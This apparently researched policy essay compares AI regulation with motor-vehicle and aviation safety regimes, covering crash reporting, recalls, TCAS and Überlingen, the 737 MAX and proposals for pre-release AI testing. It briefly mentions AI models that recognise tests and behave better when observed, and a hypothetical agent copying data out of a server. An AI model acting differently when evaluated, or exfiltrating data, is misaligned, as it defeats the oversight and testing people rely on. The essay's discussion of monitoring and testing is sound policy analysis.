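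In *The red flag for AI*, Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, compares this law to the demand that a person review AI decisions before they take effect. He argues that such reviews would hold AI to human speed, just as the Act held cars to walking pace. He would reserve them for the few decisions that seriously affect an individual. For other decisions, he prefers testing before release, live monitoring, circuit breakers, and review by a different AI model.

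He is right about the cost, but the comparison is unfair to reviewers in one respect. The walker with the flag warned bystanders but didn't check the driver's decisions. The closest modern equivalent is a notice telling customers that they are dealing with AI. Someone who reviews a refused loan can correct a mistake, which the walker couldn't do.

The larger problem is what replaced the flag, which for decades was very little.

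| Year | Change in Britain |
|---|---|
| 1896 | Light vehicles no longer need a person walking ahead |
| 1903 | Number plates and driving licences, but no test; a 20 mph limit |
| 1930 | Compulsory insurance; Parliament abolishes the speed limit for cars |
| 1935 | A driving test for new drivers; a 30 mph limit in built-up areas |
| 1967 | A legal alcohol limit, with breath tests |
| 1983 | Compulsory seat belts in front seats |

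In 1930, Britain had about 2.3 million motor vehicles, and about 7,300 people died on its roads. In 2024, it had more than 40 million vehicles and about 1,600 deaths. The death rate per vehicle was roughly 80 times as high in 1930. Regulation accounts for only part of the improvement, along with better roads, cars and hospitals. But after Britain stopped requiring a person to walk ahead of motor vehicles, it waited 39 years to begin testing drivers, and many people died in the meantime.

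This is an argument for having the replacement ready before removing the human check, not for keeping the flag. Nobody could have walked ahead of vehicles at the speeds people wanted to travel. Palmer at least names replacements, which puts him well ahead of the Parliament of 1896, but several of the controls used on roads still have no AI counterpart.

Even the modern system tolerates about 40,000 deaths a year on American roads. Streetsblog California's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) attributes this to what political leaders accept as "safe enough" rather than to any danger inherent in driving. Anyone who proposes to govern AI like traffic should say whether they would accept a similar toll.

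### Judging what a system does instead of what it could do

*We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) takes the analogy furthest. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of Databricks, points out that every person is capable of crime, yet societies punish acts rather than locking everyone up as a precaution. He thinks AI law focuses too much on how developers build systems and how those systems perform in tests.

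His main reason is practical. To certify an agent in advance, a regulator would have to foresee every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that nobody has invented yet. He proposes three principles instead:

- Independent assessors should examine how systems behave in real use, continuously. Testing before release remains as a baseline.
- Regulation should target demonstrable harms. Whatever is illegal for a person stays illegal when an AI does it, and regulation should go no further.
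- Duties should grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure. Companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix faults quickly should get some legal protection.

Stoica could gain from lighter rules before release and more evaluation afterwards, because his companies sell tools for building AI and one of them, Arena, compares AI models. But his point about testing is sound, because no ordinary test of a coding agent would have included the stray access token that the agent at PocketOS found.

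The comparison with prison is much weaker. Testing a model before release is like a driving test, which people must pass even if they have never harmed anyone. Societies also control explosives to limit what people are able to do, whether or not they have done any harm. Stoica lists driving among his examples and accepts "baseline qualifications", so the disagreement is over how demanding the baseline should be.

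Punishment also deters only those who can fear it. Drivers slow down when they see a police car because they don't want to be fined. A model can't be fined, so the penalty has to deter the company behind it, and companies compare the fine with the cost of complying. Suppose that monitoring an agent properly costs $2 million a year and removes a 10% chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $1 million, so a company that cares only about money will skip the monitoring. A small company may ignore even a huge fine, because it can't lose more than it owns.

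It may also be unclear which company in an agent's supply chain to punish. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility usually depends on what a party could have foreseen. Each firm can therefore argue that it couldn't have known about the fault. Reed and colleagues add that an agent is less predictable than an employee because it doesn't reach decisions the way a person does.

Some harm also cannot be undone. Stoica's approach suits the shop's refund agent quite well, because a regulator who finds a pattern of wrongful refusals can order repayment, but a penalty cannot make a leaked medical record private again. The case for strict advance checks therefore rests mainly on irreversible harm, as it does for individual actions.

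The hardest objection to answer seems to be that copies of a model fail together. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 1% chance per year of losing $50,000 through a fault in their agent. If the faults are unrelated, about 100 shops lose money every year, and the total stays close to $5 million. If all the shops use the same model and a single fault hits them all, they lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in the other. The average loss is the same, but an assessor who watched the shared model's conduct for five years would most likely see a perfect record. Insurers would have the same trouble setting premiums, which may help explain why some are excluding AI from coverage.

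A mild version of this has already happened in San Francisco, where a power cut on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they first send remote staff a request for confirmation. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and stationary taxis added to the congestion. Human drivers made their own decisions at each junction, some of them badly, but they didn't depend on a shared remote team.

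Cars from several companies can also make the same kind of mistake. Popa (2026) reported in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* that driverless vehicles were entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, gave developers until the end of July to present solutions.

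### Rules for cars with no driver

With automated cars, lawmakers have had to decide what remains of traffic regulation when the driver is gone.

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, but they won't take effect at once. The forum passed identical texts under two treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The US, China and Canada belong instead to a 1998 agreement without this mutual recognition. According to a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), the 1958 version counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so 13 objections before the end of January 2027 would block it.

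The rules require a manufacturer to do several things, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) summarises:

1. Run an audited safety management system, a standing procedure for finding hazards, reducing them and checking the result, for as long as the driving system is in use.
2. Show that its test methods, including simulations, are credible.
3. Demonstrate that the car poses no unreasonable risk.
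4. Monitor and report how the cars perform on the road, and fit each with a data recorder.

The third step is a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with setting a single performance figure that every car must reach. A safety case can cover hazards that no single number captures, but the manufacturer writes it, so its value depends on how hard the authority looks for flaws in it. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

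Britain has gone further in replacing the driver in law. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* says that a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if no individual is controlling it or monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. Live supervision therefore can't be part of the case for authorising one. The Act puts other things in its place:

- A named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is generally responsible for ensuring that the car keeps meeting the required standard.
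- The authorisation names the self-driving feature and the places and conditions in which it may operate.
- Where nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey.
- If a car asks a person to take over, it must allow enough time, keep driving safely meanwhile, and cope if the person doesn't respond. The 0.2-second alert in Tempe would fail this test badly.
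- The minister can suspend an authorisation on suspicion, before an inquiry has finished. A single traffic offence is sufficient grounds.

Much of this would transfer to AI agents. Having a named company addresses the supply-chain problem that Reed and colleagues describe, and limiting an authorisation to certain places resembles limiting an agent to a list of permitted tools. But the arrangement is untested because the Act's main provisions are not yet in force. The UK government expects the detailed regulations by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

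The Act requires the principles for judging these cars to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The government's consultation on those principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), argues that this is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It proposes judging cars on five kinds of behaviour: vehicle control, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. British agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use.

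Critics of the "careful and competent" standard told the government that it was too low for machines that never get tired. The government replied that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that adding one would delay cars likely to save lives. That reply is reasonable, but "careful and competent" doesn't specify a measurement either. An examiner can see whether a car gives way properly, but can't tell in an afternoon whether it will kill someone once in 50 million miles or once in 200 million.

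### What American companies must report

The US relies more on finding faults after cars are on the road, although Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is now drafting requirements for how the cars behave. Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered companies to report certain crashes. It issued the current order on 24 April 2025, and according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, it took effect on 16 June 2025. The order covers both automated driving and driver assistance, where the car steers and brakes but a person must keep watching.

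| What happened | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Lesser property damage | No report | Report the following month, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car hit something |
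| A near miss | No report | No report |

AI incident laws should copy the way the order sets deadlines. A company's deadline runs from when the company receives information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the claim. This makes it harder for the company to postpone the deadline by investigating slowly.

The 2025 version of the order is less demanding than earlier ones. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says that the agency dropped the one-day deadline for certain crashes and no longer requires many duplicate reports and reports of minor damage. The agency expects companies to spend about 19,200 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,300. In the notice, it also rejected requests for mileage data, near-miss reports and independent verification. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash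 reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version leaves out some crashes and does little about companies that under-report.

NHTSA argues that the order is meant to give early warning, not to rate safety, and that verification would delay the warnings. That is a good reason to accept reports before they are verified, but not a reason to skip checking a sample afterwards. The lack of mileage data is a more serious problem. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving and 3,700 for driver assistance, but without mileage, nobody can tell from those figures which is safer.

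### The part of the crash that Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over out of traffic, as it was programmed to do in such cases. It dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

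The car hurt her by pulling over, which was a safety feature. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but the designers hadn't provided for a person trapped under the car. Designers of automatic stops for AI agents face the same difficulty, because the actions an agent takes to clean up after a fault can also do damage.

The next day Cruise met regulators and played them a video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had tried to show all of it, but a poor internet connection had interfered. The firm also found that employees who knew about the dragging hadn't mentioned it because they wanted the video to "speak for itself". Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left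 out the dragging.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine on top of a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. The suspension surely had more effect than the fines, which were tiny for a company losing billions. California could suspend Cruise because it needed a permit to operate, but most companies that run AI agents don't need one.

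The omission came to light because a crash on a city street leaves other evidence, such as witness statements, firefighters' accounts and hospital records. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a company's computers, the company may have the only record of it. Refusing to require outside verification, as NHTSA did, would be much riskier in that case.

### One recall for a whole fleet

Identical software also has an advantage, because an engineer can correct every copy at once, whereas human drivers have to be found and persuaded individually. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo taxis illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. By the time Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, it had already sent them corrected software, so none had to visit a garage.

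The correction didn't fully work. The district kept recording violations, and the total had passed 20 by January 2026, when the NTSB opened an investigation. The district could check Waymo's repair because its buses carry their own cameras. A company that fixes a fleet of AI agents needs a similar outside check, such as the payment company's records in the case of the refund agent, because a failed update will also affect the whole fleet.

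### How many miles prove a car safe?

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal failure in every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To be 95% confident of an upper limit on p, a tester looks for the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean miles, for example, the tester can say that the failure rate is probably below one in 100 miles.

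*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show this with 95% confidence, which is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover it. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. The study concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test-driving alone.

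Fleets have grown much larger since then. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It was covering more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in early July.

But at least two people died over those miles in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In both cases somebody else ran into the Waymo, but the human rate includes such deaths too. With two deaths, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 6.3/n, or 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, which is twice the human rate. Waymo would need about 580 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to bring the limit down to 1.09. Its cars may well be much safer than the limit suggests, but that can't yet be shown from the death count.

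Injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. The figures below come from Waymo's comparison with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 80 | About 440 | −82% |
| Any injury | About 180 | About 1,020 | −82% |
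| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |

The improvement varies with the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. This makes sense if other people's mistakes caused many of the remaining crashes, since even a carefully driven car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports required by law and published the data for others to check. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't establish that the cars are "careful and competent" in the British sense. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and the cities in the comparison get little snow. These are good reasons not to apply the figures to snowy mountain roads, but they are unlikely to explain a difference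 of 3 against 58.

Software changes are a bigger problem for the 3/n rule. Driverless Future, a blog, objects that such calculations treat crashes as independent events with a constant rate. If Waymo replaced its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths, a version's own record would show only that its death rate was below about 17 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate. To claim more, Waymo has to argue that the new version resembles the old one, and safety cases are meant for arguments of this kind.

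AI agents build up experience much faster than cars. To show that its agents cause a disaster in fewer than one action in 10 million, an organisation needs 30 million actions without a disaster, which 1,000 agents together taking 60,000 actions an hour would complete in three weeks. But reviewers can miss agents' failures more easily than fatal car crashes, which are almost impossible to miss, because a wrongly refused refund can look exactly like a correct refusal. If reviewers notice a fraction d of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n actions with no detected failure is 3/(dn). If they caught 13.6% of failures, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the organisation would need about 220 million actions with no detected failure, which would take five months.

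## What aviation regulation offers as a model

Aviation divides authority between people and machines according to how much time is left before a possible collision. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart while there are minutes to spare. In the last half-minute, an onboard computer issues instructions to climb or descend, and the pilots must follow them even if a controller has told them to do the opposite.

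The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, describes three layers of protection against collisions. Planners design routes and limit the traffic in each area. Controllers then keep individual aircraft a set distance apart. If both layers fail, pilots rely on what they can see from the cockpit and on an airborne collision avoidance system, usually TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System).

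### The last forty seconds

TCAS queries nearby aircraft by radio about once a second and works out their distance from how long each reply takes. It then estimates how long the pilots have:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) apart and closing at 900 knots would meet in 40 seconds. A light aircraft at the same distance, closing at 300 knots, would take two minutes, so the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) can alert the pilots later. An alarm set at a fixed distance would come too late in the first case or too early in the second.

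An encounter between two equipped aircraft goes like this:

1. Between 20 and 48 seconds before the closest approach, TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre yet.
2. Between 15 and 35 seconds before it, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb". The first system to choose a direction transmits its choice, and the other takes the opposite. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses.
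3. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and must start the manoeuvre within five seconds. If TCAS reverses or strengthens the advisory, the pilot has two and a half seconds.
4. The pilot reports the advisory. From then on the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path.
5. TCAS announces "Clear of conflict", and the controller takes over again.

Responding within five seconds matters because the aircraft has little time to change altitude. Suppose TCAS issues a command to climb at 1,500 feet per minute when a level aircraft is 25 seconds from the closest approach, and the pilot pulls up as firmly as the rules expect. The aircraft gains about 460 feet (140 metres) by the closest approach if the pilot starts after five seconds, but only 210 feet if the pilot starts after 15.

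EUROCONTROL used radar to assess how pilots in European airspace responded to collision-avoidance advisories. Eight seconds after the initial advisory, pilots were responding correctly in only 55% of cases. In the rest, they did too little, did too much or went the wrong way, even though the task has a loud alarm, a single instruction and regular training. Advisories are also rare, with airlines' records showing about one per 3,000 short- and medium-haul flights. A pilot who makes 500 such flights a year would get one about every six years.

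Most of these lapses do no harm, because in over two-thirds of European advisories the aircraft still have their normal separation when the advisory comes. The FAA reports a safety study which estimated that TCAS cuts near mid-air collisions by more than 90%. The study also found that TCAS itself causes a few.

### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, reconstructed what followed in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

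The controller was working alone at two workstations with different radio frequencies. His colleague was resting, which managers had allowed on quiet nights for years. Maintenance work on the radar system had switched off the visual warning of conflicts, and the controller didn't know this. The main telephone lines were also down. A controller in Karlsruhe got an automatic warning about the two aircraft 128 seconds before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone. Meanwhile, the Zurich controller was guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen.

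| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | Has not noticed the conflict |
| 43 | Receives an order to descend | | Orders the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS: "Climb, climb"; the crew starts to descend | TCAS: "Descend, descend"; the crew obeys | |
| 33 | A co-pilot points out that TCAS is telling them to climb | | |
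| 29 | Acknowledges the second order | | Repeats the order and gives the wrong direction for the other aircraft |
| 22 | | TCAS: "Increase descent" | Returns to the Airbus |
| 13 | | Reports a "TCAS descent" | Does not hear the report |
| 8 | TCAS: "Increase climb"; the crew keeps descending | | |
| 0 | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The co-pilot who questioned the descent was right, but he was the fifth man in the cockpit and had no duties on that flight. The instructor in command told him that the controller was guiding them down.

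Either plan alone would probably have worked. Both aircraft descended about 1,100 feet, so if one had stayed level, they would have passed roughly that far apart. The controller gave his order seven seconds before TCAS issued its own, and his screen could not show him that it had. The Boeing's crew told him about their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, when one of them was back in his seat and the frequency was free.

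The rules should already have made clear whether pilots were to follow the advisory or the controller. ICAO (2002) reminded governments that, under its 1997 training objectives, pilots were to follow the advisory if the two conflicted. But the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and BFU found the published rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

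There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two large airliners nearly collided over Japan and people on board were injured. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) notes that in both this incident and the Überlingen collision, a controller's instruction conflicted with an advisory and a crew manoeuvred against the advisory. The Japanese investigation report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen.

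### The machine's instruction comes first

ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2004). Pilots must now follow a TCAS advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO (2003) also forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory, and it gives warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground precedence over TCAS.

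TCAS has far less information than a controller about where aircraft are going. Its instructions take priority because it updates every second, whereas ground radar takes four to ten, and because the two aircraft's systems coordinate to send them in opposite directions. A pilot who overrules one of the systems breaks that coordination. The FAA describes a later software change that allows more reversals of these instructions, so that one aircraft's system can better adapt if the other crew disobeys. The new standard was ready in June 2008, six years after the collision.

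The same conflict can easily arise with AI. Suppose a security system disconnects a server because an AI agent is copying data out of it, and an engineer who sees only that the server has failed reconnects it. Each response makes sense on its own, so the company needs to decide beforehand which takes precedence, tell the engineer when the automatic stop is active, and define when control returns to people.

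Some aircraft now fly collision avoidance manoeuvres automatically. Airbus offers an autopilot function that follows the advisory while the pilots monitor it, and EUROCONTROL reports that about a third of A320-family and A330 aircraft had it enabled in September 2021. On small drones, the collision avoidance system responds automatically by default within a second, whereas a remote pilot takes five to ten seconds. On larger drones, the pilot can respond first, and the system manoeuvres if the pilot does nothing. OpenAI's monitoring similarly pauses suspicious activity when staff haven't resolved an alert in time.

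### How likely a failure may be

Regulators also control aircraft before anyone flies them. A manufacturer lists what could go wrong with each system, classifies the consequences, and shows that the worse ones are rarer. For large airliners, the usual limits are:

| Severity | Typical consequence | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
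| Major | Much more work, or less control of the aircraft | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries or a small number of deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is.

Engineers can't test an aircraft for a billion hours, so they combine the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and only a failure of both in the same hour is dangerous, the combined rate is once in 10 billion hours. This calculation greatly underestimates the risk if the sensors share a cause of failure, such as a batch of faulty parts. Copies of an AI model can also fail together.

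Software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate, and a programming error produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise. Aviation regulators therefore require more evidence of careful specification and testing where a software fault would do more harm, and don't try to calculate the fault's probability. AI developers will need a similar substitute for probability estimates, because they cannot justify a figure such as one in a billion for an agent's misconduct.

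### The pilot in the 737 MAX calculation

A severity rating can depend on what the manufacturer expects people to do. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. If the pilots countered it with their trim switches, it could activate again five seconds later.

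Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software "major" in normal flight. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing based this rating on assumptions, consistent with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act at once and follow a memorised procedure. Boeing put pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the tail movement, not the sensor failure behind it. In the real failure, the control column also shook and the crew received warnings about unreliable speed and altitude readings.

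On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, Boeing's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered all but the last few. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* says a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening.

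On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a similar failure. By then pilots had been told about the problem, and this crew appears to have used the switches that disconnect the electric trim. But the nose was already too low, and they had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold it up. About half a minute before impact the electric trim came back on, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

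The arithmetic shows how much Boeing was asking of pilots:

crash rate = rate of unwanted activation × share of crews who fail to recover

If unwanted activations happen once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a "major" failure, and crashes are allowed only once in a billion, then no more than one crew in 10,000 can fail to prevent a crash after an unwanted activation. The fault occurred on three flights, and the crews on two of them failed to prevent a crash.

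There was already evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, compared with the roughly four seconds assumed in the guidance, and judged the result catastrophic. After the first crash, the FAA prepared a risk assessment dated 3 December 2018, which is among the slides in a U.S. House hearing record. The FAA estimated that an uncorrected fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction.

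The certification process made such assumptions harder to challenge. The FAA authorises manufacturers' employees to do some of its checks, because it lacks the staff to do them all and the manufacturers' engineers know the designs best. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The House committee's Democratic staff blamed "regulatory capture", meaning the regulator had come to serve the company it oversaw. Their report also notes that Boeing and the FAA both suggested the certification had complied with the rules.

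Regulators grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event, and never push harder than pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots now train for the failure in a simulator. A December 2020 US law gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf, required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS, and ordered a review of assumptions about pilots.

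In announcing seven recommendations, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". Aerospace America reports that the recommendations call for testing how pilots respond when they face every alert that a real failure would set off.

Companies that use AI agents should likewise test their reviewers under realistic conditions before relying on human approval as a safeguard. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands and would have failed most such tests.

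### Finding the next hazard

Certification deals with hazards that someone has already identified. To find others, airlines and air traffic services must also run a safety management system. ICAO's standards require them to name a senior person who is accountable for the system and to train staff to use it.

TCAS, for example, can detect that an aircraft is climbing fast but not that its autopilot is about to level off. It can therefore raise an alarm when two aircraft are approaching adjacent levels as planned.

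1. Monitoring finds the hazard. In EUROCONTROL's radar data, 64% of first advisories told pilots to level off.
2. ICAO recommends a remedy. Pilots who know that another aircraft is nearby should climb or descend no faster than 1,500 feet per minute over the last 1,000 feet.
3. Radar shows whether pilots are following it. More than half of the level-off advisories came at over 2,000 feet per minute.
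4. Airbus adds a function that slows the climb automatically after a traffic alert.

Organisations are most tempted to skip the third step. Without it, everyone could have assumed that the recommendation had solved the problem.

Zurich's air traffic service adopted a new safety policy in October 2001 but hadn't put it into practice by the night of the collision. Nobody had assessed the risk of the radar work or of leaving one controller in charge. Written notices about the work didn't list which equipment would stop working, and the controllers hadn't read them. BFU recommended having at least two controllers on duty at all times, a clear signal when the conflict alert is unavailable, and telephones that switch automatically to a backup.

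In 2024 the FAA extended the requirement for a safety management system to large aircraft manufacturers. Boeing had already adopted one voluntarily, but an expert panel set up by Congress found that year that many Boeing employees did not understand it, and that managers and staff saw the company's safety culture differently. Such a system also needs information, much of which aviation gets from protected staff reports and flight recorders.

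### Machine learning on aircraft

Aviation regulators are cautious about AI in their own field. Conventional certification traces each piece of software to a written requirement. But a neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so engineers can't point to the part that implements a particular rule.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It proposes gaining experience with learned AI in low-risk uses first. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work alongside one, and Level 3 systems act largely by themselves. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2, and only models that stop learning before approval. Developers must define the conditions in which a model may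 operate and detect when it leaves them. EASA began consulting on formal specifications in November 2025.

Regulators already accept a collision-avoidance system whose individual choices no engineer wrote by hand. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, chooses its advisories using tables that computers optimised in advance over a vast number of simulated encounters. The tables don't change in flight, so regulators can test exactly what the aircraft will carry. Katz (2025) includes ACAS X among the solutions that regulatory bodies have validated and accepted. The European Commission (2025) updated the technical standards in its airspace rules in February 2025, and the version for large aircraft gained approval for European airspace in March.

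An AI agent that stores notes from earlier tasks, and whose provider updates its model every few weeks, would not fit neatly into any of these categories. Aviation regulators would probably forbid the changes until someone had tested them.

### An FAA for AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating the most powerful AI models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. He had previously favoured laws that mainly required developers to disclose their safety practices, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, and cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

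The proposal would work as follows:

1. A developer trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power.
2. A qualified third party tests it for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
3. If the risk is unacceptable, the government can block the release or reverse it.
4. The developer protects the model from theft and promptly reports safety incidents in the four areas.

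The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The power to block would apply only to the four dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares Amodei's proposal with similar ones from two rival developers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, starting with voluntary reviews, and Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Only Amodei's proposal would immediately give a federal agency the power to block a release.

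Amodei welcomed the Trump administration's June 2026 executive order as an incremental step towards a greater government role, and said that Anthropic's proposal went further. According to Axios, the administration has publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", fearing that it would slow American companies in their race with China. But it intervened twice that summer over access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. If a government is going to block releases anyway, it would do better to publish its tests and provide a right of appeal than to improvise.

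Critics fear that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. If testing cost $5 million, it would be 0.5% of the budget for a model that cost $1 billion to develop, but half the budget for one that cost $10 million. A high computing threshold would exempt most small companies, but it would not help a smaller developer that crossed it and gave its model away.

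The Boeing 737 MAX is evidence of a different kind of capture, in which the regulator depends on the company for expertise. This could be worse in AI, where many of the people best able to test a new model work for its developer or a competitor. Also, if developers could choose and pay private testers, strict testers would lose customers. A government could reduce this problem by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the testers itself.

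Amodei also concedes in a footnote that, with a fixed list of safety requirements, those that matter little can end up taking 95% of the effort, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. He was describing Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the company can rewrite at any time. A law is much harder to rewrite, which is another reason to leave such details to an agency.

Others, such as Ion Stoica, object that tests before release miss how a system behaves in use. Some AI models can also recognise a test, and may behave better when they do. Aviation has no real parallel to this, since a wing bends the same amount whether or not it is being inspected. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but the most realistic tests give the model access to real systems, which can go wrong, as AISI's exercise in July showed.

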